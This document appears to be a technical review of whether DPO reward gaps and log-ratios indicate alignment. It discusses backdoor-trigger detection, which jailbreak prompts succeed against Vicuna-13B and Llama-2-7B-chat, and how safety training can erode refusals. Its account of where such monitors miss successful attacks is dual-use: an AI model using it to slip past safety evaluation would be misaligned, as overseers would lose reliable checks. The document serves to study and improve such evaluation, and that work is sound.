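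The response pairs also made the test easy, because the harmless and harmful responses were so distinct. In all three examples that Xie and colleagues print, the harmless response is "Please don't do that" and the harmful one opens with "Yes!". Rando and colleagues likewise report that two of the five models often give nearly the same refusal whatever the request. Real failures can be much less distinct, such as an answer that opens with a warning and then complies.

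The 20 percent rate of negative gaps on plain prompts deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, which takes it as a sign that the models are reasonably aligned. The sampling should have favored a positive gap, because this time the harmless response comes from the distribution under test. Random variation is a poor explanation. If the trigger made no difference on a prompt, both responses would come from nearly the same distribution, and the gap would be about equally likely to be positive or negative, with or without the trigger. If 40 percent of prompts were like that, the rate would be 20 percent without the trigger but only about 80 percent with it, and the observed rate with it is 99 percent. The remaining possibilities are that the models sometimes comply without a trigger, or that some gaps are negative on prompts where the model still refuses.

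These backdoors also differ in kind from ordinary failures of alignment such as jailbreaks, which Xie and colleagues treat as naturally occurring backdoors. When a backdoor was planted, the training labels favoured the harmful response, so "reward misspecification" is literally true. In an ordinary jailbreak there may have been no such label, and the model may have failed because its training included nothing like the prompt. The backdoor test therefore supports the measure in the case that best fits its theory.

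### Telling successful prompts from unsuccessful ones

A second experiment used Vicuna-13B, a chat model without a planted trigger. Xie and colleagues used the 104 test instructions from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, each paired with a target response that complies. They recorded which adversarial versions of these instructions got past the model's refusals, then tested how well the reward gap and the target loss each separated the successes from the failures.

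They report an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.97 for the reward gap and 0.82 for the target loss. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful prompt as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Prompts with a gap below zero almost always succeeded, but many prompts with a very low target loss still failed.

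This is stronger evidence than the backdoor test, because the outcome is the model's own answer and the model could have refused. Several features of the design still make the gap look better at picking out failures than it is.

In the experiment, an answer counted as a success if it contained none of the words on a list of typical refusals, such as "Sorry". The harmless response used to compute the gap was the model's own answer to the original request, which for an aligned model is usually a refusal. The gap therefore partly measures how likely a refusal is, and the success test checks whether one occurred. The target loss doesn't include the probability of a refusal, so some of the gap's lead over it must come from this overlap.

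The word list is itself a crude way to judge answers. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automatic methods with the majority verdict of five graduate students on 200 AdvBench instructions. Their four models included Vicuna-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above. The results of matching refusal phrases correlated poorly with the human verdicts. An answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still be off the subject, too vague to help anyone, or wrong. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem, since a widely used method based on GPT-4 overstated the success rate by 27 percent on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six evaluators differed substantially in how well they agreed with human labels, even when they used the same judge model.

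Xie and colleagues used two other judges, GPT-4 and a safety classifier called LlamaGuard, to compare methods of attack, but they computed the AUROC of 0.97 with the word list. That figure therefore measures how well the gap predicts the absence of a refusal, which is related to harm but not the same thing.

Some of the adversarial prompts came from a search for low reward gaps, and the rest came from an older method that searched for low target loss. The newer method succeeded more often on this model, with 48 percent of first attempts working against 20 percent for the older one. Pooling the two groups can make the gap look more predictive than it is, because a low gap partly identifies which method produced the prompt, and the method alone predicts success to some extent. Selection can also make a measure look less predictive, because prompts chosen for low target loss vary little in target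 loss, and prompts chosen for low gaps vary little in their gaps. Computing AUROC separately for each method, or on prompts that people wrote without considering either score, would remove the doubt.

The reported comparison cannot show whether the reference model helps, because it compares the full gap with the target loss alone, which leaves out both the refusal and the reference. A more natural comparison is with the aligned model's log-odds of the two responses, which is the gap without the reference model. If the reference part were the same for every prompt, these log-odds would rank the prompts in the same order as the gap and also score 0.97. The reference can help only to the extent that its own preference between the responses varies from prompt to prompt in an informative way.

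Xie and colleagues list Llama-2-7B as the reference model for all of their attacks, with no exception for Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B is a finetuned version of Llama-2-13B, so the gap in this experiment apparently mixes the effect of finetuning with the difference between a larger and a smaller base model. They acknowledge that the reference should ideally be the model before alignment, but say that this requirement can be relaxed in practice. When they searched for prompts that defeat Llama-2-7B-chat, replacing the reference with the much smaller TinyLlama-1.1B left success within ten attempts at 10.6 percent but reduced success on the first attempt from 4.8 percent to zero. Removing the reference reduced both to zero. These results show that a reference is useful in the search, but not that the gap measures alignment.

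### A model whose gaps stayed positive

The sign of the gap was a less reliable guide for Llama-2-7B-chat. Its reference model was Llama-2-7B, the base model from which Meta built it. For the other models whose gaps Xie and colleagues plotted, the gaps were mostly positive on the original harmful requests and around zero on the adversarial versions, where nearly half were negative. Llama-2-7B-chat's gaps were also lower on the adversarial versions, but all of them were still positive.

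Xie and colleagues see this as evidence of the model's robustness, and the broad pattern fits that view. On the first attempt, the same kind of attack succeeded for about half of the instructions with Vicuna-13B but for only 5 of 104 with Llama-2-7B-chat. With ten attempts, it succeeded for 11 of the 104 on Llama-2-7B-chat. Those successes are few, but an auditor who treated only negative gaps as failures would apparently have missed all of them.

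Within a model, prompts with lower gaps can be riskier even if zero is the wrong cut-off. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the 0.97 for Vicuna-13B is not evidence that zero is the right cut-off. Better support for zero is that negative gaps nearly always went with successful attacks on that model. The results for the two models suggest that a negative gap is a good reason to inspect a prompt, but that a positive gap is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. An auditor would have to choose the cut-off for each model using examples with known outcomes.

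The cut-off matters even more in screening ordinary traffic, where failures are rare and false alarms are a serious problem. The experiment with Vicuna-13B contained only harmful requests, so it did not measure the false alarm rate on harmless ones. A high AUROC also does not guarantee good performance at a strict cut-off. If the scores of successes and failures both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean catching about 63 percent of the successes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the failures. An AUROC of 0.82 would mean catching about 15 percent at the same false alarm rate.

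### Work since 2024

Later researchers have reused the reward gap more than they have retested it. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between safe and unsafe responses with four explicit reward models instead of log-ratios. They found that the gap shrank on a class of prompts where models often fail to refuse. This is consistent with a link between small gaps and alignment failures, but they did not test the log-ratio version.

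The least favourable result comes from *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025), which used the raw log-ratio to try to detect jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each response's score was its log-probability under a copy of the model finetuned to stop refusing, minus its log-probability under the original aligned model. The benign examples included harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of benign examples, the score caught 0 to 10 percent of jailbreaks, depending on the type of attack. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations caught 66 to 100 percent.

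Dividing by a second model's probability even seems to have hurt performance. The response's log-probability under the aligned model alone did better than the log-ratio on six of the seven types of attack, and reached 57 percent on one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that their finetuned copy may be a poor stand-in for the unaligned behaviour they had in mind. Another likely cause is that raw log-ratios from different prompts have no common zero, which is why Xie and colleagues preferred a gap. The experiment had no second response to subtract, so it is evidence against the raw log-ratio but doesn't test the reward gap. It does show how poorly the raw log-ratio can perform when an auditor has no labelled pairs of responses.

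Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the gap itself to choose training data. The DPO loss gives a reason to expect this to work. It weights each pair of responses by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 0 for a large positive gap, 0.5 at a gap of zero, and close to 1 for a large negative gap, so DPO would still update the model strongly on a pair with a low gap. Qi and colleagues call a negative gap a "preference inversion".

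They computed gaps with a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B and used its own SFT checkpoint as the reference, the pairing the theory requires. From each of four preference datasets, they kept the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest gaps and trained a different model on them with DPO. GPT-4o then judged the new model's answers against those of a standard baseline. After a correction for length, the new model won 17.9 to 20.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Training on all the data gave 17.8 to 18.7 percent, and training on a random 10 percent gave 16.6 to 19.6 percent. Before this training, the model won 2.6 percent.

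Training on pairs chosen by gap thus gave results about one percentage point better than training on randomly chosen pairs. It also did as well as training on the full data or better on all four datasets, to within a few hundredths of a point. The pairs with the lowest gaps include those on which the DPO-trained model contradicts the human or automatic label. If most of those labels were wrong, training on them should have made the model worse. Training on them helped slightly, which suggests that many low gaps mark preferences the first model had failed to learn.

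Qi and colleagues also trained explicit reward models on the selected pairs, but on three of the four datasets, training on all the data gave a better overall score. On one dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61 percent with the selected tenth and 84 percent with all the data. They warn that faults in the model that computes the gaps can affect which pairs are selected, since a biased model will give low gaps to pairs that contradict its bias and high gaps to pairs that agree with it.

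## Does a large reward gap mean that the model behaves well?

A model with a large reward gap can still behave badly. The gap means that training greatly raised the odds of the better response relative to the worse one. If those odds started low enough, the model still gives the worse response a higher probability. The model may also write neither response, because the gap compares only two of the many it could give.

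### Two prompts where the sign misleads

The table shows two harmful prompts, with probabilities chosen for illustration. The log-odds compare the refusal with the harmful answer, and the reward gap is the aligned model's log-odds minus the reference model's.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reference → aligned | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.001 → 0.05 |
| Harmful answer, reference → aligned | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
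| Log-odds, reference model | +4.50 | −6.2 |
| Log-odds, aligned model | +3.81 | −2.1 |
| Reward gap | −0.69 | +4.1 |

On prompt 1, the aligned model is 45 times as likely to refuse as to give the harmful answer, but the gap is negative because training made the harmful answer twice as likely. On prompt 2, training made the refusal 50 times as likely, which produces a large positive gap, but the harmful answer is still eight times as likely as the refusal. An auditor who sorted prompts by reward gap would inspect prompt 1 first.

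The negative gap on prompt 1 still matters, because training meant to make the model safer doubled the chance of harm there. The developers would want to find out why, even though the gap isn't a sign that the model fails on that prompt.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs on which the aligned model raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Pairs with no change get half credit. If the labels are certain and no reward gap is exactly zero, the score is one minus the misspecification rate. Wills and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean that the preferred response is now more likely than the rejected one, or even that its probability rose.

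Prompt 2 may resemble the attacks that worked on Llama-2-7B-chat despite positive gaps. The gap's better results on Vicuna-13B may have come mostly from the log-odds it contains.

### How often the worse response stays likelier

The reward gap and the model's log-probabilities often rank responses differently on real data. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, examined a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferred and rejected responses. In almost half of the training pairs with a positive reward gap, the rejected response still had the higher log-probability, averaged per token to offset the effect of length.

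In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured "ranking accuracy", the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They consider this more important in practice than the sign of the gap, because developers sample responses from the aligned model, not from the ratio of two models. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, four chat models trained with DPO or RLHF scored 40 to 42 percent. Averaging each response's log-probability over its tokens raised the scores to 53 or 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

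DPO's loss compares the aligned model's log-odds with the reference model's, not with zero. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the reference's log-odds as a target margin. If the reference gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one, the target is negative, so the aligned model can reach a low loss while still giving the worse response the higher probability.

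Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the exact threshold. If the reference favours the worse response by $c$ nats, the aligned model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta c}\right).$$

On prompt 2 above, $c$ is 6.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.51 at the gap in the table. It must fall to 0.43 before the refusal becomes as likely as the harmful answer. Long responses can differ by much more than 6 nats, and if $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

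Training usually stops well before DPO has corrected most of the reference model's ranking errors. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

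Even perfect training on a correct reward can leave the worse response more likely than the better one. At the optimum, the gap equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the better response. If 73 percent prefer it and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is about 10 nats. If the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability 12 nats higher than the better one, the aligned model will still give it a log-probability about 2 nats higher.

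These results don't show that the models wrote bad answers, because the two responses in a preference dataset often come from other models, and the aligned model may be very unlikely to write either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues advise against measuring quality by ranking accuracy.

### How a preferred response can lose probability

The gap can also grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so dividing both probabilities by 100 would leave it unchanged. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.30 to 0.10 and that of the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.01. The reward gap is then +1.9 nats and the loss has fallen, but 0.39 of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared.

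Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Researchers had already noticed the falling probabilities, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) still reports that DPO tends to drive both probabilities towards zero.

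A language model scores each possible next token by computing a vector that summarises the text so far and taking its inner product with the token's own vector. The result is the token's logit. Razin and colleagues show that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the summary vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning. Any other token gains probability to the extent that its own vector points in the remaining direction.

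In a toy example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for how common the word is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, 2). Suppose training moves the summary vector by twice this difference and leaves the word vectors unchanged.

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before → after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | (1, 1) | +5.0 | 0.10 → 0.51 | +1.64 |
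| "No" | (−1, 1) | +3.0 | 0.70 → 0.49 | −0.36 |
| "Never" | (−1.5, −1) | −5.5 | 0.20 → 0.00003 | −8.86 |

The reward gap between "No" and "Never" is 8.5 nats, yet "Yes" has become more likely than "No". An auditor could have found the problem from the gap between "No" and "Yes", which is −2.0 nats, but only by thinking to test that pair.

Limited capacity can have a similar effect. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a model with one adjustable parameter and three possible responses, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Raising the parameter increases the logit of the middling response and lowers that of the best one by the same amount. If the data mostly compare the middling response with the worst, DPO raises the parameter. When the logits shift by 1, the gap between the middling and worst responses is +1 nat, but the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85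 because the best response has become rare.

### What happened to refusals

Razin and colleagues first tested displacement with one-word answers. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. For Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and words of agreement again gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was benign because other spellings, such as "yes", gained instead.

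They then tried ordinary safety training, with refusal as the only aim. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from a chat model that already refused most such requests. A judge model labelled refusals as better than non-refusals, and an explicit reward model broke ties. They then trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
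|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and held-out prompts showed similar drops.

The reward gap on the training pairs must have looked good throughout. In DPO, every gap starts at zero and the loss is a convex, decreasing function of the gap, so a fall in the average loss means the average gap is positive. An auditor who used the training pairs would have concluded that alignment was working while Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half of its refusals.

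However, both responses were refusals in over 70 percent of these pairs, whereas the reward gap proposed for safety testing compares a refusal with a harmful answer. That comparison would probably have given a negative value on the prompts where the model switched from refusing to complying. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting the gap on just any pair of responses, but weaker evidence against trusting it on a well-chosen pair.

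Razin and colleagues also found a way to predict which training pairs cause displacement. To compute their CHES score, they add up a model's hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. When they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the score's range, the groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the preferred responses' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

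When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Pairs tended to have high scores when both responses were refusals or neither was. The researchers think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

### Three ways for a gap to grow

A reward gap of 2 nats could come from log-ratios of +3 for the preferred response and +1 for the rejected one, of −1 and −3, or of +0.5 and −1.5. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask when training produces the last pattern, in which the rejected response becomes less likely and the preferred one does not.

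Every training step on a pair combines a push to raise the preferred response and a push to lower the rejected one. Write $s_w$ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise it, and $s_l$ for the same gradient for the rejected response. The loss gives the two pushes strengths $d_w$ and $d_l$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is usually positive, which means that lowering one response tends to lower the other as well. For positive $\rho$, the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

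$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert}.$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain.

DPO always pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down with equal strength, so its ratio is 1. If the two gradients have the same length, 1 lies inside the band. But if $\rho$ is 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one's, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio is then below the band, so both probabilities drop even as the gap grows.

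They also built a correction that rescales the two pushes to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. With Mistral-7B, the correction raised DPO's average score from 24.3 to 36.4 on six benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning rather than safety. On one multiple-choice science test, the score rose from 23 to 61 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose by only half a point. The correction made almost no difference for several other training methods that had worked well without it. So staying in the band seems to help when training would otherwise go badly wrong, but small departures from it may do little harm.

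The condition describes a single small training step and requires gradients, so an auditor can't check it from two finished models. The auditor can still report the two log-ratios separately to show the result of training. If both are strongly negative, other responses have gained probability, and the auditor needs to sample from the model to see what it writes.

### When raising the better response stops helping

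One way to try to avoid displacement is to ensure that the preferred response gains probability. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that this does not reliably produce a better model. They trained models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, using six settings for each. They used an explicit reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

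Shi and colleagues found that the best models had a moderate likelihood of producing the better responses and a moderate margin over the worse ones. Increasing either did not consistently improve the results. With DPO and a related method called IPO, very wide margins were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 training steps. The margins were measured without a reference model, but that hardly matters for comparing runs from one starting model on the same pairs, because subtracting the reference's average margin would shift every run by the same amount.

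Their explanation is that slightly lowering the likelihood of the better responses lets a model use more varied wording, which seems to help on new prompts. Lowering it too far lets the model produce irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. Models that gave the better responses a higher likelihood, however, answered factual questions more accurately.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that require only the aligned model. The first is a fall, after a rise, in the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly it spreads probability among them. The second is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall when the answers began to get worse.

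Two other experiments showed the same pattern. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers rose together early in DPO training. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising, but GPT-4 preferred its answers less often. Meng and colleagues trained models to reach a minimum margin between better and worse responses. Models trained with a larger minimum ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but past a certain point their answers lost more comparisons. All three experiments relied on automatic judges, though the judges and training setups differed.

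### Measures that need no reference model

The most direct alternative to the reward gap is to use the aligned model's log-odds without subtracting the reference model's. For the two prompts at the start of this section, these log-odds are +3.81 and −2.1, which correctly rank the prompts by how concerning they are.

Comparing against a reference model partly cancels the effect of length. A 200-token answer has a very low probability under both models, and taking the ratio removes most of this shared effect. Without a reference, one usually divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Meng and colleagues use this average as the reward in SimPO, a training method without a reference model. When they left out the division, the models wrote long, repetitive text.

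*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) used the same average to measure how often a model favours the better response in 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for testing explicit reward models. The table shows the share of pairs on which each Qwen2.5 model gave the better response the higher average log-probability.

| Model size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
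|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.615 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| 3 billion | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| 7 billion | 0.726 | 0.771 |

Finetuning improved agreement with the labels at every model size, although the confidence intervals overlap for the two smallest models. Size mattered more than finetuning, since the 7-billion-parameter base model, without instruction tuning, agreed with the labels about as often as the finetuned 3-billion-parameter model and much more often than the smaller finetuned models. A high score may therefore reflect a capable base model, and the base model's score is needed to see how much finetuning contributed.

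Agreement was lower on the pairs about safety and refusals than on those about code, so the overall score is a poor guide to safety. Li also cautions that likelihood is not the same as preference, since a response can have a high probability because its style or format is common, without being more useful or safer.

A simpler measure for refusals uses only the first token of the reply. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) defines the refusal–affirmation logit gap as the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal minus the highest logit among tokens that begin a compliant answer. The gap is the model's log-odds between those two tokens, so a gap of 3 means that the refusal token is about 20 times as likely as the compliant one.

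Li and Liu found that alignment widened this gap on 97.5 to 99.8 percent of toxic prompts in three model families. Measuring that change again requires a reference model. If the same two tokens have the highest logits before and after training, the amount of widening equals the reward gap between them. By that measure alignment succeeded on almost every prompt, yet Li and Liu conclude that the resulting margins can be thin. The size of the margin in the aligned model, rather than the amount of widening, shows how close a prompt is to getting a compliant opening.

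The first token also doesn't always show whether the model complies with a request, since a reply can open with "Sure" and then decline, or apologize and then comply.

### Choosing a number for the question

| Quantity | Models needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of one response | Both | Did training make this response more likely? |
| Reward gap | Both | Did training shift the odds towards the better response? |
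| Log-odds of two responses | Aligned model | Which of the two does the model favour now? |
| Share of sampled responses that a judge finds harmful | Aligned model | How often does the model cause harm on this prompt? |

The log-odds are closer to behaviour than the gap is, but they also cover only two responses. If a refusal has a probability of 0.0002 and a harmful answer has 0.0001, the refusal is twice as likely, but the other 99.97 percent of replies could be anything. A model can also rank two answers correctly without being able to produce the better one. Finding out what a model will do requires sampling its responses and judging them, which has its own difficulties.

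Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, though. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred samples will almost certainly miss it. Comparing log-probabilities can show that a particular harmful answer has become ten times as likely as before.

Computing a reward gap requires the aligned model's log-odds, so a paper can report both without extra computation. A positive gap with negative log-odds suggests that training moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. If the gap is negative but the log-odds are positive, this suggests that the model's good behaviour on that prompt came from the reference model and that training has begun to weaken it.

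## Does the log-ratio still rank responses correctly when the wording changes?

The log-ratio does not reliably rank responses correctly when the wording changes, at least in models trained with DPO. It is computed for one exact string of tokens, so training can make one refusal more likely while making another with the same meaning less likely. In comparisons with explicit reward models, log-ratios used as implicit rewards usually ranked reworded responses less accurately, although they often did as well or better on maths and code.

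### Two rewards from the same model

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer. The language model turns the prompt and response into a hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The extra layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $u$, so the explicit reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, whereas the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

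Researchers can train an explicit reward model and an implicit one from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. For the implicit model, this is DPO's loss. Any difference in the results then comes from the formula for the reward.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward, with half credit for ties. For an implicit reward, Wills and colleagues call this contextual preference accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues use "ranking accuracy" for a different measure, which compares plain probabilities. The explicit model is a control, because if it ranks many more pairs correctly after the same training, bad labels can't explain the implicit reward's extra errors.

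### Weaker results on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the log-ratio, or implicit reward, with an explicit reward model using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two rewards performed about equally, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90 percent of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

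When Mistral-7B was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit reward ranked 81.1 percent of held-out Arena pairs correctly, compared with 78.8 percent for the explicit reward. On the other datasets, the implicit reward was less accurate, at 62.6 percent compared with 64.6 percent.

New datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. In one test, they kept the source of the prompts and used new responses from versions of Llama-3-8B. In the other, they kept the task, summarisation, but switched from Reddit posts to news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

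There were exceptions: after training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit one on two of the five other datasets, and 12 points better on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 51 percent on RewardBench's safety pairs and the explicit one scored 52 percent, both close to guessing. An auditor therefore can't assume that either kind of reward ranks responses well on safety after training on a general preference dataset.

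The difference also affected further training. In each of two rounds, Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses from a DPO-trained model, then trained the model on those labels. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

### Ranking an answer without being able to write it

One proposed explanation, which Lin and colleagues repeat, is that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model assigns the reward and writes the responses. To reward correct solutions, the model might have to learn to produce them, and finding a solution is often harder than checking one.

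Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that ranking doesn't require this. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of

$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The log-ratio can be 3 nats higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect one in every pair, even if training makes correct answers at most 20 times as likely. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank every pair correctly and still succeed only once in 50 million attempts.

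One experiment tested ranking with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the better response and an invalid ordering of the points as the worse one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit reward.

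The researchers then used the model with the implicit reward to sample one route for each training network and each new one. None of the routes was valid. A random ordering of ten points traces a particular cycle only about once in 180,000 tries, so a model that had learned nothing about writing routes would have done about as badly.

This means the proposed explanation does not hold in general, because writing is much harder than checking in this task, yet the implicit reward did not perform worse.

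### Why a paraphrase can lose when the original gains

Razin and colleagues instead trace the weaker ranking to the effect of each training step on responses outside the training data. Their analysis assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer changes. For an explicit reward, a step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to prompt $\bar x$ by a positive multiple of

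$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle.$$

A new response's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Representations capture much of a text's meaning, so the score usually rises for a paraphrase of the preferred response too, even if it shares no words with the original.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient. Call the new response's token $a$ and the training response's token $b$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities at their two positions. The coefficient is

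$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_t p(t)\,q(t).$$

Terms from the preferred response count positively and terms from the rejected one negatively. If the two tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive. If they differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms would, $\rho$ is often negative.

Suppose a model gives one-word answers to a question, with probability 0.4 each for "yes" and "certainly" and 0.1 each for "no" and "nope". Training uses "yes" as the preferred response and "no" as the rejected one. In the terms from the preferred response, $\rho$ is 0.54 for "yes" and −0.46 for "certainly", so these terms raise "yes" and lower its synonym almost as strongly.

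The next table continues the same example to the point where training has raised the logit of "yes" by 2 and lowered that of "no" by 2. For the explicit reward, suppose the hidden representation is a single number that measures agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "nope".

| Reply | Probability before → after | Log-ratio | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
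| "yes" | 0.40 → 0.85 | +0.76 | +2.0 |
| "certainly" | 0.40 → 0.12 | −1.24 | +1.8 |
| "no" | 0.10 → 0.004 | −3.24 | −2.0 |
| "nope" | 0.10 → 0.03 | −1.24 | −1.8 |

The log-ratio separates "yes" from "no" by 4 nats, as intended, but it is the same for "certainly" and "nope" because raising the probability of "yes" lowered both of their probabilities by the same proportion. The explicit reward separates all four replies correctly because it is computed from the network's representation of their meaning.

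Unlike likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response itself loses probability, this can happen while the preferred response gains.

Razin and colleagues prove that the zero in this example holds more generally. Their theorem assumes fixed hidden representations, one-token responses, and training data that both kinds of reward can fit perfectly. It also assumes that training starts from the reference model and takes small enough steps. Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on any pair of tokens absent from the training responses is exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. Training changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the training responses, so the logits of the other tokens stay the same. The log-ratios of those other tokens all change by the same amount, so the difference between any two stays at zero, and each tie counts as half correct.

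With enough training, the explicit reward ranks an unseen pair correctly if the direction that best separates better from worse training responses also separates that pair. Its accuracy on unseen pairs therefore depends on how well the original model represents meaning.

In practice, training changes the whole network, and responses run to hundreds of tokens, many of which also appear in the training data. The theorem explains how the failure can arise but doesn't predict how large it will be.

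### Agreement in other words

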